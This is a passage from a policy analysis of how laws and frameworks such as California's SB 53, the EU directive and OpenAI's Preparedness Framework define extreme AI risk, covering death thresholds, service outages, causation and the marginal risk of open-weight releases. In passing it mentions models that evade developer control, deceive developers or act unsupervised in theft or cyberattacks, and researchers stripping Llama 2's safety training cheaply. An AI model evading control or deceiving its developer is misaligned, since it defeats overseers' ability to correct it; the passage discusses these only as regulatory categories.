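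Newsom's advisers had recommended concentrating on dangers that go beyond those of earlier technologies such as search engines. The committee justified the bill's definition of catastrophic risk by arguing that the kinds of conduct it lists met that description. This argument supports the choice of conduct but does not help decide whether the threshold should be 50, 100 or 5,000.

A public reason for choosing 50 is hard to find, if one exists. The same amendments that lowered the number also made it harder to add several attacks together. The two changes could have been a bargain, but the committee's explanation of the definition doesn't mention one.

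The agreement between the three states on 50 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because New York and Illinois probably copied California's number for consistency rather than examining the question independently. TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* reported that New York's original bill applied to the death or serious injury of 100 or more people. The state then rewrote the bill, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes how the changes brought its revenue threshold and penalties into line with SB 53. Illinois followed the same template, though another bill in the Illinois General Assembly used a threshold of more than 100 people. Matching California is sensible when the same few companies have to comply in every state.

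OpenAI's number has a similar history. In 2023, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* referred to the severe harm or death of "many individuals". OpenAI replaced "many" with "thousands" in the 2025 version and explained that it set a high bar to ensure that the gravest risks get attention in proportion to their size. This reason supports a high number, but it would justify 100,000 as well as 1,000.

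These figures are conventions, as most speed limits are, but they are still useful because a specific number gives clearer guidance than a word like "significant." A drafter who borrows one shouldn't cite it as a finding about how much harm society can bear.

### One incident, or several?

Suppose a group uses a model's expert help to make a nerve agent. Over two months, the group releases the agent in ten railway stations and kills 20 people in each. The attacks share a plan, a recipe and perpetrators, and together they kill 200 people.

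The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would clearly have covered the ten linked attacks as a scheme, because it applied to harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The enacted version covers only a "single incident". If each station is a separate incident, the attacks don't cross the line no matter how many there are, because each one's toll of 20 is below the threshold of 50.

A lawyer for the state could read the text differently. The act refers to an incident "involving a frontier model doing" one of the listed things, which here is giving expert-level help with a weapon. If the model gave that help once, the lawyer could argue that the help was the incident and that all 200 deaths arose from it. The developer's lawyer would reply that the legislature removed wording that fitted this case exactly. The act doesn't define "incident", and the developer may well have the better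 argument.

The single-incident rule matters more for reporting than for risk assessment. Large developers have to assess catastrophic risks in advance, and the rule shouldn't change that assessment much, because a model that can help make enough nerve agent to kill 20 people can probably help make enough to kill 51. But developers must also tell the state about "critical safety incidents", which include harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. If no single attack was large enough, the developer could argue that it had nothing to report, even after ten stations had been attacked.

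The rule is more of a problem for harms that are small and numerous. If a model working on its own stole $10,000 from each of 200,000 people, the total would be $2 billion. The definition doesn't specify whether this would be one incident with 200,000 victims or 200,000 separate incidents.

Even so, the legislature had reason to be wary of adding up harms from separate incidents. A popular model may have hundreds of millions of users, and over several years it might play some part in 50 otherwise unrelated assaults. Counting them together would make almost every popular model a catastrophic risk. Shevlane and colleagues addressed the same problem by requiring the harm to be large even relative to the scale of deployment.

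The July wording was a better solution because unrelated crimes are not a scheme. Its weakness is that a "course of conduct" could stretch over many years. A drafter could address this by adding attacks together only if the same people carried them out under a common plan within, say, twelve months. The attacks on the ten stations would then count as one event, but the 50 unrelated assaults would not.

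### Which causes count?

A definition can cover any sufficiently large harm or only harm that comes about in certain ways. SB 53 has a closed list. The model must have done at least one of the following:

- provided expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acted without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, in a way that was either a cyberattack or would have been murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it
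- evaded the control of its developer or user

(How much the model must have contributed, and what the act excludes, are questions about causation for a later section.)

The list leaves out many serious harms. If someone used a model to design a conventional bomb that killed 300 people, the act would not treat this as a catastrophic risk, because conventional bombs aren't on the list and the bomber was supervising the model. The act also would not count a model that killed 60 patients by giving hospitals the wrong doses, because an unintentional error isn't murder or assault.

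The July draft covered a model that could "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack, but the enacted version covers only attacks that the model carries out with no meaningful human oversight. Suppose a criminal gang with little technical skill directs a model through every step of an attack that shuts down a hospital network, and 80 patients die. The harm is outside the definition because the gang was in charge, even though it could not have carried out the attack without the model.

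This fits badly with the committee's explanation of the list, that each item used to require expert knowledge. The committee's example was that a large cyberattack once took a skilled computer scientist, whereas a model can now write the malicious code and also find weak points on its own. Writing the code is a case of a model helping unskilled people, who will often be supervising it. The wording the committee was defending in September applies only to a model finding weak points on its own.

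A closed list has the advantage of telling developers what to test for. A company can hire biologists to find out whether its model helps with pathogens, but it can't test for every way in which more than 50 people might die. A list also protects developers from being held responsible for any large accident in which someone happened to be using their product, which is important when a law carries penalties.

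OpenAI defines severe harm by its size, without listing causes, and decides separately which areas to track. In the April 2025 version of its framework, these were biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. An area must meet five conditions to qualify. There must be a plausible route to severe harm and a way to measure the relevant abilities. The outcome must also be severe, impossible to bring about with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Areas that fall short can go on a second list for further research, as nuclear and radiological weapons did.

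A harm that nobody has foreseen can therefore count as severe before it is on any list, and OpenAI can add it without redefining the term. But OpenAI can also remove an area when it becomes inconvenient. A legislature could avoid that problem and keep most of the benefit by leaving the definition of harm open and letting a regulator amend the list of causes in public, with reasons. California's act gives no regulator this power, so adding conventional explosives, for example, would take a new law.

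### A line or a scale?

Any single threshold treats nearly identical cases differently. If a developer expects the worst plausible attack with one model to kill 49 people and with another to kill 51, only the second model poses a catastrophic risk under California law, though no one could estimate either number that precisely.

A graded scale is the usual remedy. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) sorts harm into six levels of severity, and "Extreme" is the fifth. Duties can then increase with the level, so a small change in the estimate has a small effect. A scale also distinguishes 60 deaths from 60 million, which SB 53 puts in the same category.

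"Extreme" means different things in the two systems. Seger and colleagues set no upper limit on it, while the other system ranks it fifth of six levels, with one above it for something worse.

A scale still has sharp cutoffs. Six levels have five boundaries, and a developer might argue for the lower side of each. More levels also require more precise estimates. Suppose a developer thinks that an attack would kill about 300 people, but that the true figure could be anywhere from 30 to 3,000. With a single line at 50 deaths, most of that range is above the line, so the developer can treat the model as over it. If the scale has boundaries at 50, 500 and 5,000, the same attack could belong to any of three levels. Estimates of harm from attacks that have never happened are often at least this uncertain, so a scale with many levels may be more precise than the evidence supports.

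California's SB 53 also has, in effect, a short scale of harm, so its 50-person threshold matters less than it seems to. A developer has to publish a risk framework because of the computing power it has used and its annual revenue (more than $500 million), whatever harm its models could do. The threshold mostly determines what the framework has to discuss and which events the developer has to report. The developer must also report some events that cause much less harm, such as a loss of control of a frontier model that injures one person.

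Under SB 1047 the line would have mattered more, because a model on the wrong side of it could have been unlawful to release. For a drafter, the most useful distinction seems to be between a duty to plan and a duty to withhold a model. Planning for harms that might kill 51 people is a small expense for a large company, and if the number is too low, some of the planning is wasted. Keeping a model's weights from the public can greatly burden thousands of researchers and small firms, so it should require a larger harm and better evidence. A rule that imposes both duties could reasonably have two thresholds. OpenAI already has two. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the legal figure of 50 and notes that the *Preparedness Framework*, which uses a figure in the thousands, may define catastrophic risk differently.

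Whether a low threshold benefits developers depends on what the law attaches to it. A separate bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in property damage. Developers would not have been liable for critical harms if they had published the required safety documents, followed their own protocol and not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer could have claimed this protection if an attack killed 100 people, but if it killed 99, the bill would have left their families' ordinary right to sue untouched. Lowering the threshold to 50 would therefore have protected developers in more cases, whereas under SB 53 it would have given them more duties.

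## Setting the line for disruption to key societal functions

A three-day failure of card payments might kill nobody and damage no property, but shops would close and people without cash would struggle to buy food. Such an event would fall under "disruption to key societal functions" in Seger and colleagues' definition. A drafter applying that phrase needs a list of functions and a threshold for disruption, but Seger and colleagues supplied neither.

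It is easier to write a rule about deaths than about lost services, because deaths can be counted and each one counts the same. Lost services have no comparable unit because the same outage can harm some people far more than others. Ten hours without electricity is a nuisance to someone with a torch and a gas stove, but it can kill someone on a home ventilator.

### Which functions are "key"?

Governments have already drawn up lists of critical functions that a drafter can borrow. The *National Critical Functions Set*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), lists 55, including supplying water, transmitting electricity, providing medical care, processing payments and conducting elections. A function qualifies if its "disruption, corruption, or dysfunction" would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy, or public health or safety. "Corruption"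 is a useful word to copy because a payment system that stays online but sends money to the wrong accounts is arguably worse than one that stops.

CISA's list also includes insurance, education, and research and development, though a country could do without new insurance policies for a week. The list helps a drafter decide which functions to consider, but it has no figures for how long people can manage without each one.

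CISA's *National Critical Functions Resources* dates the set to April 2019. Earlier American efforts listed important places instead, with poor results. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a federal database of key assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, when it included petting zoos and water parks. San Francisco had entered its whole light rail system as one asset, while New York had entered its subway stations separately. After Congress demanded better quality control, a later list had shrunk to 1,404 assets by May 2021. A list of functions also suits AI models better, because a developer can test whether a model helps people attack power grids but usually can't say which substation they would pick.

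The European Union's 2022 directive on critical entities, the companies and public bodies that provide essential services, has a comparable list of eleven sectors, including energy, health, drinking water, banking and food. The European Commission keeps a more detailed list of services in these sectors, and national governments can add their own. A drafter who expects society to depend on new services, perhaps including AI, might prefer this arrangement to a fixed list in a statute.

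Shevlane and colleagues went beyond services by including disruption to the "social and political order", from war to the decay of public debate. A list of functions covers some of this. Cancelling an election disrupts a function that CISA names, and the EU directive counts damage to the systems that protect the rule of law as an incident. A war would disrupt dozens of functions on any list, so a drafter has little need to list war separately.

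Public debate is harder to include because nobody can measure what share of it a country has lost or date its recovery. It also tends to decline slowly, without a single event for a regulator to examine. A workable compromise is to list elections, courts and government services as key functions and cover the quality of debate under a separate rule.

### How to measure a lost service

The simplest measure multiplies the number of people affected by the time they go without and the share of the service they lose:

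lost person-days = people × days × share of service lost

If a water company can supply only half the normal amount to 1 million people for ten days, the loss is 5 million person-days.

Many people would consider an attack that shut down the hospital systems serving 200,000 people for 30 days worse than one that cut off power to 60 million people for half a day. Measured in person-days, however, the blackout is five times as bad, at 30 million compared with 6 million for the hospital attack. Most people in the blackout would lose an afternoon's work and eat a cold dinner, whereas perhaps 2,000 of the 200,000 would need urgent hospital treatment during the month. If 5% of those died because the nearest working hospital was too far away, the attack would have killed 100 people.

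Person-days can mislead even when comparing outages of the same service. Thirty million person-days without power could mean 60 million people for half a day or 1 million people for 30 days. Batteries and backup generators cover much of what matters on the first day. By the second week, many generators have run out of fuel, water pumps have stopped, and people have probably begun to leave.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines and reporting template* (2025) addresses these problems for governments that have to apply the directive. It recommends considering whether the users are elderly, disabled or children, whether they need the service at a particular moment, and whether a small number of users depend on it heavily. If users have no viable alternative, the Commission generally considers the impact more significant, however many of them there are. Under this guidance, the disruption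 to the 200,000 people without a hospital could easily count as more significant than the disruption to the 60 million without light.

The Commission also suggests judging an alternative by whether people can reach it, how quickly they can switch to it, how good it is and what it costs. A second hospital 20 minutes away with plenty of spare beds would make the hospital attack much less serious, even though the attack would affect the same number of people for the same number of days.

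One failure can also cause others. A power cut may stop card payments and water pumps, so the Commission encourages governments to count indirect users and to ask how many other sectors depend on a service. That is sensible, but people who lose both power and water could be counted twice. A drafter can avoid this by recording each lost service separately and counting each person once.

Setting a separate minimum for people affected, duration, share lost, substitutes and recovery time avoids most of the argument that combining them into one index would cause. With an index, someone would have to decide how many hours without electricity equal an hour without an ambulance, and few people would accept the answer.

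### When is disruption "significant" or "serious"?

Under the EU directive, governments must consider six criteria when deciding what counts as a "significant disruptive effect": the number of users, how far other sectors depend on the service, the degree and duration of the impact, the provider's market share, the area affected, and the provider's importance given the alternatives. The directive gives no figures, but each government may set its own thresholds, which it must report to the Commission.

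EU governments use this test to decide which organisations must prepare for emergencies, so it has to be fairly easy to meet. The water company in a mid-sized city could meet it. The directive also requires those organisations to report significant disruptions, usually within 24 hours, and a good reporting rule should cover small events as well as large ones. A drafter who borrowed "significant" from EU law to define extreme risk would get a far broader category than the word suggests.

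The EU's AI Act uses much stricter wording. Under the Act, a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure is one of the outcomes that make an incident "serious". Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), used nearly the same words to match the draft Act, and the final Act kept them.

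"Irreversible" is a poor fit for services, because engineers almost always restore them eventually. If the word is read literally, a month-long national blackout would fail this part of the test. An OECD article on the same definitions, *Name it to tame it*, more sensibly treats reversibility as one of several dimensions of harm. Replacing "and" with "or" would fix the problem.

A month-long blackout would still count as a serious incident under both definitions, because people would die and a single death is enough. One death is a sensible threshold for reporting an incident, but it is far too low for calling a risk extreme. A rule about model release therefore needs a less strict test for lost services and a higher threshold for deaths.

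Perset and Aranda also defined a more severe category, an "AI disaster", as a serious incident that disrupts the functioning of a community or society and "may test or exceed its capacity to cope" using its own resources. They adapted this definition from those used by the United Nations and the Red Cross.

This definition has two advantages. It allows for substitutes and vulnerable users without listing them, because a society with spare hospitals and full fuel tanks can cope with more disruption. It also suggests evidence officials could look for, such as whether the government had to ask for outside help.

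As drafted, though, the test covers too much. A bad snowstorm would meet it, because the storm "may test" a town's capacity to cope and a town is a community. A drafter who wants only extreme events could delete "may test or" and "a community or". It is harder to account for differences in capacity between places. The same attack might overwhelm one country and cause only minor disruption in another, and a developer who publishes a model's weights can't choose where people will use them. The developer would have to consider badly prepared places, which makes the test stricter than it looks.

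Perset and Aranda's definitions cover a "series of events" as well as single ones. This matters for services because short failures can add up. If an attacker cut a city's power for two hours every day, residents would lose about 30 days of electricity in a year, although no single outage would look serious.

### Four outages

AI caused none of the following four events, but they give a sense of how large disruptions have been.

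In June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world and destroyed data on the computers it reached. It disrupted banks, ministries and transport in Ukraine. The shipping company Maersk spent ten days reinstalling about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. The White House blamed the Russian military and put the damage at billions of dollars. Tom Bossert, the president's former homeland security adviser, later put it at more than $10 billion.

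In February 2024, a ransomware attack shut down Change Healthcare, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that handled about 15 billion medical transactions a year. Pharmacies couldn't check patients' insurance, and many hospitals and doctors went unpaid for weeks. In an American Hospital Association survey, 74% of hospitals reported a direct effect on patient care. UnitedHealth put its own costs from the attack at about $3.1 billion for the year. The best-known official figure, about 190 million people, counts those whose data was exposed, so it doesn't measure how many went without medicine.

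In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers at airlines, hospitals and banks. Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers, so a small share of machines can support a large share of important services. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand, and Delta Air Lines was still cancelling flights days later. Duration should therefore be counted until people have the service back.

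On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power shortly after midday, in a blackout about the same size as the invented one above. Operators restored the Portuguese grid around midnight and the Spanish one at about four in the morning, with help from connections to France and Morocco. The association of European grid operators called the blackout the most severe on the continent in more than 20 years. Reports linked a handful of deaths to it, including three members of one family who apparently died of carbon monoxide poisoning from a generator. Spain's main business federation estimated the economic loss at €1.6 billion.

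The table shows whether each event would meet each test if an AI system had caused it. The SB 53 row is based only on the size of the harm, not on the act's list of causes. Several entries are judgement calls because the tests leave much open to interpretation.

| Test | NotPetya | Change Healthcare | CrowdStrike | Iberian blackout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupts a function on CISA's list | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
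| Significant under the EU directive's criteria | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Serious and irreversible" disruption (AI Act, OECD) | Probably not | No | No | No |
| AI disaster (OECD) | Arguably, in Ukraine | Arguably | Probably not | Arguably |
| Extreme for Shevlane and colleagues | No | No | No | No |
| Large enough for California's SB 53 | Probably | Unclear | Unclear | Probably not |

The blackout would still be a serious incident under the AI Act and for the OECD, because people died.

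These four events are among the worst service failures of the past decade, and the most expensive of them cost about a tenth of the $100 billion at the bottom of Shevlane and colleagues' range. A definition that uses their figures for lost services would cover almost no recent peacetime disruption except Covid-19. A definition that relies only on CISA's list or the EU's criteria would cover all four events and many smaller ones.

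Drafters can test any proposed line by asking whether the Iberian blackout should count as extreme. Most people in Spain and Portugal were back to normal within a day or two, which is a good reason to say no. But someone who could cause such a blackout at will might do it every week, or choose the coldest night of January.

Duration is also the hardest thing for a developer to predict before release, and it depends heavily on the kind of attack. If a model can only help someone switch off parts of a grid, operators may be able to restore them within hours. If it can help someone destroy large transformers, the power could be off for months, because replacements take a long time to build. A developer should therefore assess how long the damage would take to repair, rather than assume that the next blackout will be as short as the last one.

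### Costly outages in state law

California's SB 53 covers casualties and property loss but has no separate test for lost services. The New York and Illinois acts also lack one, as did SB 1047, although that bill mentioned attacks on critical infrastructure.

Suppose an AI model acting without human supervision attacks a payment network and stops it for a week. Nobody is hurt and engineers recover all the data, but businesses lose $8 billion in sales. It isn't clear whether this counts as a catastrophic risk under SB 53. The act also covers intangible property, so the state's lawyer could argue that the use of the payment system was intangible property that businesses lost. The developer's lawyer would reply that the sales businesses failed to make were never their property.

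The developer might not even have to report the attack. The act's other reportable incidents involve death or bodily injury, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that increases catastrophic risk.

All four of the outages above cost more than $1 billion by at least one estimate, but much of that was lost business and recovery costs. NotPetya is the clearest case of property damage because it wiped data from so many computers.

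The gap is probably small for power, water and hospitals. A blackout long enough to be extreme, for example, would almost certainly kill more than 50 people or ruin a billion dollars' worth of goods and equipment, so the existing tests would cover it. The gap is harder to dismiss for payments, benefits or elections, where even a very damaging failure may kill no one and destroy no property. If a cyberattack forced a state to cancel an election, there would be no deaths or property damage to count under SB 53's harm test.

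A separate test would also help developers recognize reportable incidents sooner. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. Officials know on the first day how many hospitals are offline, but the resulting deaths may show up only months later, when statisticians compare the month's death count with the normal number. If the threshold depends on deaths, the developer may not know until then that it had an incident to report.

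### Graded wording for lost services

A drafter who wants to add a service test can use the severity levels in a survey of experts as a model. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts how much harm 24 kinds of AI risk might do by 2030. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity. The survey described each level with examples of ten kinds of harm, including damage to infrastructure. The table shows the infrastructure examples next to the deaths and financial losses for each level.

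| Level | Infrastructure | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Brief or local outage | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Power cut across a city | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | Several towns lose services; hospitals unable to function | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Several cities without power; national internet blackout | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
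| 5. Catastrophic | Several countries without power | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more |

The examples are the best feature of the scale. Most people can picture a city without power, and two officials who disagree about what "significant" means might still agree that an event looked more like level 4 than level 3.

None of the infrastructure examples includes a duration or a number of people affected. Level 5 on the scale means the collapse of infrastructure across a continent or the world, but the example is "multiple countries without power". Spain and Portugal both lost power in April 2025, so the example would put that blackout, with a handful of reported deaths, at the same level as an event that kills more than a million people.

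The survey began in September 2025, five months after the blackout. An expert who took the example literally would have counted the blackout as a recent catastrophe that AI did not cause, and might have given the top level a higher probability than a colleague who was thinking of a million deaths. This is a reason to be cautious about the survey's most striking result, that the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if nobody took further precautions. Saeri and colleagues warned that the examples at each level might not be equivalent, and that experts might have concentrated on one kind of harm.

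The scale also ranks the two invented attacks in the wrong order. The half-day blackout would be level 4 or 5, depending on how many countries it reached. The month without hospitals would be level 3, because "hospitals unable to function" is one of the examples there. The infrastructure column mostly measures how far a failure spreads, so it tends to rate large, short events above small, long ones.

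The financial column has a smaller flaw, which is that it assigns no level to losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues raised the bottom of the catastrophic level from $10 billion to $100 billion after pilot testing suggested it was too low, but they left the top of the severe level at $10 billion. Bossert's figure for NotPetya, "more than $10 billion", falls just inside this gap.

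Adding a minimum duration would correct most of the infrastructure column. A drafter might write the upper three levels like this:

- Substantial: several cities without power, or a region without working hospitals, for most of a day
- Severe: the same for a week or more, with no adequate substitute
- Catastrophic: several countries without power, or without working hospitals, for a month or more

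The durations are only examples. With these changes, the Iberian blackout would count as "substantial" and the month without hospitals as "severe". If extreme risk started at "severe", a model that could help with the hospital attack would count as an extreme risk, but one that could only cause a half-day blackout would not.

Payments and other services would need their own examples, and the attack on Change Healthcare would be a good case to test them on. The disruption looks severe because it was national and lasted for weeks, but many providers switched to competitors or filed paper claims, and UnitedHealth lent providers billions of dollars to cover the missing payments. Whether the attack crossed the line would depend on whether an emergency loan is an adequate substitute for being paid.

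## Deciding what counts as caused by the model or by its release

Suppose investigators had found that the gang behind the Change Healthcare attack planned it with an AI model. They would have to work out how much of the disruption to attribute to the model, since the gang might have managed without it or with a rival company's model. If the gang had downloaded the model's weights, the investigators would also have to ask whether the developer could have prevented the attack by keeping the weights private.

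Definitions of extreme risk often merge three questions:

- Could the harm happen at all?
- Does the model make it likelier?
- Does open-weight release make it likelier than structured access would?

A hypothetical example shows why the answers can differ. Suppose the annual chance of an attack that kills 50,000 people is 1% without a particular model, 1.1% if the developer offers the model only through a monitored service, and 1.5% if the developer publishes the weights. The published model adds 0.5 percentage points, 0.4 of which come from the decision to publish the weights instead of offering only monitored access. The attack is possible in all three cases, so anyone who asks only whether it could happen will blame the model for the full 1.5%, even though the risk was already 1% without it.

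Now suppose the service's safeguards are useless, so the chance is 1.5% under either arrangement. The model is just as dangerous, but keeping the weights private does not reduce the risk. To reduce it, the developer would have to fix the safeguards or not offer the model at all.

Seger and colleagues' phrase about physical harm and societal functions describes a harm without specifying its cause, so by itself it helps only with the first question. Shevlane and colleagues' rule of thumb depends on whether a model's abilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, but what a model can do may be very different from what it adds to what is already available. If ten free models could already do the same thing, an eleventh would still count as highly dangerous under their rule, even if publishing it changed almost nothing.

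### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 is mainly about whether the model makes the harm more likely. It covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will "materially contribute" to the harm, but the text in AGORA doesn't define these terms. "Foreseeable" presumably means a careful developer could have anticipated the harm, and "material" seems intended to exclude remote possibilities, though the act sets no probability threshold.

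SB 53 describes the causal link with the words "materially contribute." This looks easier to satisfy than the test lawyers often use, which asks whether the harm would have happened "but for" what the defendant did. Suppose a trained chemist making a nerve agent gets stuck on a problem that would take him two more months to solve. A model solves it in an afternoon, and he goes on to kill 200 people. He would have succeeded eventually without the model, so its help fails the "but for" test. The state could still argue that expert help with a critical step was a material contribution. It could hardly argue this if the model had only corrected the spelling in his notes. A drafter who wants less room for argument could specify a measure, such as how much the model reduces the time, cost or skill an attack requires.

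SB 53 doesn't separate the risk of a model from the risk of its release. Under the act, a developer "deploys" a model by making it available for use, modification or copying, so running a chatbot and publishing the weights both count. A developer can therefore assess the total risk of an open model without estimating how much lower the risk would be if it kept the weights private.

The act also has three exclusions. One covers lawful activity of the federal government. Another covers harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. This seems to add little, because the main definition already requires a material contribution. The most important exclusion covers information that a model outputs if people can already get it, in a "substantially similar form", from "a source other than a foundation model".

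The clause excludes public information because a developer shouldn't have to treat its model as a catastrophic risk for repeating what is in a library book. The last few words of the clause matter more for open models, because they mean that another company's open model does not lower the baseline. Suppose one company's open model gives out a dangerous method that isn't in any book or on any website, and a second company's new model then gives out the same method. The second company can't use the exclusion, even if millions of people have downloaded the first model. The rule applies to small, old models too, because the act's definition of a foundation model has no minimum size.

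However, the clause has some gaps:

- Someone might copy the first model's answer onto a public website. The second company could then claim that the source is a website, and the state would reply that the real source is still a foundation model. The act doesn't settle this, and the problem will grow as people post more text written by AI.
- A specialised tool, such as one that only designs proteins, probably isn't a foundation model because its developers didn't design it for general use. Information from such a tool would lower the baseline.
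- The second company could drop the exclusion and argue that its model contributed nothing material, since attackers already had the first one. The wording of the exclusion suggests that the legislature would not have liked this argument, but it doesn't rule it out.

The exclusion is also limited to information. A model may help an attacker most by combining facts from 40 scientific papers into one plan, or by working out why the last attempt failed. Such a plan is probably not in "substantially similar form" to the papers, since combining the facts was the hard part.

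### The marginal-risk method

A more general way to compare a model with what already exists comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They defined marginal risk as the additional risk that society faces because of open models, relative to closed models, older technologies or some other reference point. Their method adapts threat modelling, which computer security specialists use to work out who might attack a system and how. It has six steps, illustrated here with their own example of using AI to find flaws in software automatically:

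1. **Identify the threat.** The analyst specifies the misuse, who would attempt it and with what resources. Here the attackers could be individual hackers, small groups or states.
2. **Describe the existing risk.** Attackers already had automated tools for finding flaws, some of them free.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** Organisations use several layers of protection, so that one flaw doesn't expose everything, and some pay people who report flaws.
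4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** Kapoor and colleagues knew of no attackers who had successfully used open models this way. They added that a closed model might not be much safer, because its developer would struggle to tell a criminal looking for flaws from a security team doing its job.
5. **Consider how easily people could defend against the new risk.** Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws first.
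6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** The analysis assumed that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools and would pay to use them.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low, but they reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but open image models let people without any skill make them of a specific person, and some of those models could run on a phone. The same method can therefore give reasons for or against restrictions.

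They also used the method to assess seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete, including Seger and colleagues' discussion of cyberattacks. They pointed out that an incomplete analysis isn't necessarily wrong, but it can't by itself show that open models increase the risk to society.

The baseline chosen in the fourth step can decide the outcome. Analysts measure what the model adds if they compare against the world as it is, and what open release adds if they compare against the same model behind an API. Kapoor and colleagues allowed both baselines but warned against assuming that the API version is safe, since its safeguards may fail too.

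Marginal risk alone cannot determine whether a model should be released. Kapoor and colleagues said their method cannot weigh risks against benefits or account for dangers that nobody has thought of. The second limitation matters a great deal for extreme risk, because the worst event may have no precedent.

### How the US government used marginal risk

Five months later, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, organised a report on open weights around marginal risk. President Biden had required the report in an executive order on AI. NTIA described marginal risks as those "unique to" powerful open-weight models relative to existing technologies, including closed models and smaller ones. That wording is unfortunate because, read literally, it would exclude a danger that closed models also pose but open ones make much worse,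 although in practice NTIA did consider how much worse open models would make such dangers.

NTIA's *Public Safety* section considered the threats of weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. For weapons, NTIA asked what an open model could tell a non-expert that closed models and search engines could not. It warned that information might not be the main obstacle, because an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. It found that no model then available, open or closed, helped such an attacker more than the internet did. For cyberattacks, it said the marginal risk was unclear and probably varied with the type of attack and the attacker's existing skill.

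NTIA also noted that users can cheaply undo an open model's safeguards. Researchers had removed the safety training from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200.

NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* considered restricting open weights, promoting them, or monitoring them while preparing to act. It recommended monitoring and advised against restrictions for the time being. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes the agency's explanation that quantifying marginal risks and benefits would be "extremely difficult" even with perfect predictions of future models' performance. The monitoring would include measuring how long open models take to match the abilities of closed ones, according to the Benton Institute's summary of the report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*.

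NTIA's position was reasonable given the evidence it had. But Kapoor and colleagues' review of the literature showed that evidence of marginal risk was scarce in 2024 largely because researchers hadn't looked for it, rather than because they had looked hard and found nothing.

Both papers' findings about particular models are now out of date. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two closed models released that April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability since its testing began. It said the gap between open and closed models gives defenders time to prepare, because those with access to the best closed systems can fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues had assumed that defenders would keep this kind of advantage. An analyst who repeated their six steps today would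 have to check how long the advantage lasts and whether defenders are using it.

### The baseline problem

Developers now use marginal risk to justify their own releases. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares a new coding model with the open models Qwen3-Coder, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Meta's own Llama 4 Maverick. Code World Model solved 10 of 40 hacking challenges, and the others solved between 7 and 11. It also scored at or below their level on most of the remaining tests, and Meta concluded that publishing it was unlikely to increase the risk meaningfully. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a similar standard. The company rated its first open-weight model "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, which means in part that the model doesn't materially expand the threats "relative to comparable open-weight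 models".

The trouble is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management of Open-Weight* (2026) reports that OpenAI compared gpt-oss-120b with earlier open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI on biology questions and found that they performed about equally well. Less than a year later, gpt-oss-120b was one of the models that made Meta's new model look acceptable. Another was Meta's own Llama 4 Maverick, so a company's past releases can help to justify its next one.

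Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that small increases in risk can compound over successive releases, even if each one looks acceptable. They work for Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer, so the warning does not come only from people who oppose open models.

Suppose the annual chance of an extreme attack starts at 1%, and ten releases each raise it by 20% of its current level:

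| Release | Annual chance of attack | Compared with the previous release | Compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.2% | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| Fourth | 2.1% | 1.2 times | 2.1 times |
| Seventh | 3.6% | 1.2 times | 3.6 times |
| Tenth | 6.2% | 1.2 times | 6.2 times |

A rule that allowed each release to raise the risk by up to 20% would permit all ten, and the chance of an attack would rise about sixfold without anyone deciding to accept that increase. The tenth release would add about one percentage point, as much as the entire risk at the start.

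The method can go wrong with only two releases. If two companies publish equally dangerous models in the same week, the releases together may double the risk. Yet each company can truthfully say that withholding its own model would have made little difference, because attackers would still have had the other.

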